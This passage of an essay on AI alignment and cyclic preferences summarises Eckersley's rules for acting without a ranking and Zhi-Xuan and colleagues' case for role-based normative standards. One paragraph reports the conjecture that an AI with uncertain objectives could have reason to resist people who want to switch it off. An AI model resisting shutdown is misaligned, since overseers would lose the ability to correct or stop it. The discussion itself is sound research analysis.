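The system then needs a way to act when it has no ranking. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better option or do research to break the tie. He admits none of these is ideal. Doing nothing favours the status quo. Looking for a better option would work well if the system found D, which is better than all three, but such an option may not exist.

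The other way is to give each comparison a probability of being correct. Eckersley proves that in a cycle of n judgements, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong. With three judgements, a system cannot be more than two-thirds confident in every one. The 44-step chain of pains and the comparison of its ends make a cycle of 45 judgements, so a system could be almost 98% confident in every one. This helps explain why people find it hard to say which step is mistaken.

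The panel's shares can't serve as these probabilities, because they add up to 210% and consistent rankings allow at most 200%. One fix is to lower each share by the same amount until they total 200%, which gives about 77%, 67% and 57%. Only rankings that reverse exactly one judgement fit these figures. A is then best with probability 43%, A+ with 33% and B with 23%.

Under one of Eckersley's rules, the system takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads the next most likely by a chosen margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. A leads by 10 points, so the system would choose A if the required margin were 5 points and ask if it were 20. Under another rule, the system chooses at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. With a threshold of 30%, it excludes B and picks A 57% of the time and A+ 43%.

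This approach suits people who think there is a correct ranking but don't know what it is. It misdescribes someone with essentially comparative values who is certain of all three judgements. To represent that person's views as probabilities over rankings, the system would have to lower their confidence in each judgement from 100% to about 67%, if it treated the judgements equally. Leaving pairs unranked comes closer to Eckersley's idea that people can be torn between aims they can't trade off, but it still drops two judgements the person accepts.

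Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception is large because it could include people who want to switch a system off. They may threaten its ability to bring about A, A+ or B, so it could have a reason to resist them whichever outcome is best.

### Standards in place of preferences

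Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that developers should align each system with normative standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant. They think learning a reward from people is appropriate only for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a common scale. A system also doesn't need one utility function for everything it does, because its preferences can be coherent within a task without forming a global ranking.

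For A, A+ and B, such a standard might tell an assistant to explain the three comparisons, point out that they conflict and leave the decision to the client. The assistant would not need to rank the outcomes, and it could be consistent and reliable even if the client's judgements were not. The standard would also call for different training data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about particular norms with all-things-considered preferences. A developer could ask the panel whether a response presents the choice fairly, instead of which outcome is better. People who disagree about which population is better might well agree about whether the response is fair.

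Some roles, however, require a decision. If a government has asked a planning system to act, the system cannot just explain the conflict, so its standard must specify which outcome to pursue or how to choose one. A standard that always favours A implies the same position on population ethics as a utility function that ranks A first. Its advantage would be that the people affected had agreed to it for that task. They might not agree, and their judgements about which standard is best could also form a cycle. They would then need a procedure such as a vote with a fixed agenda, whose result could depend on the order in which they compared the options.
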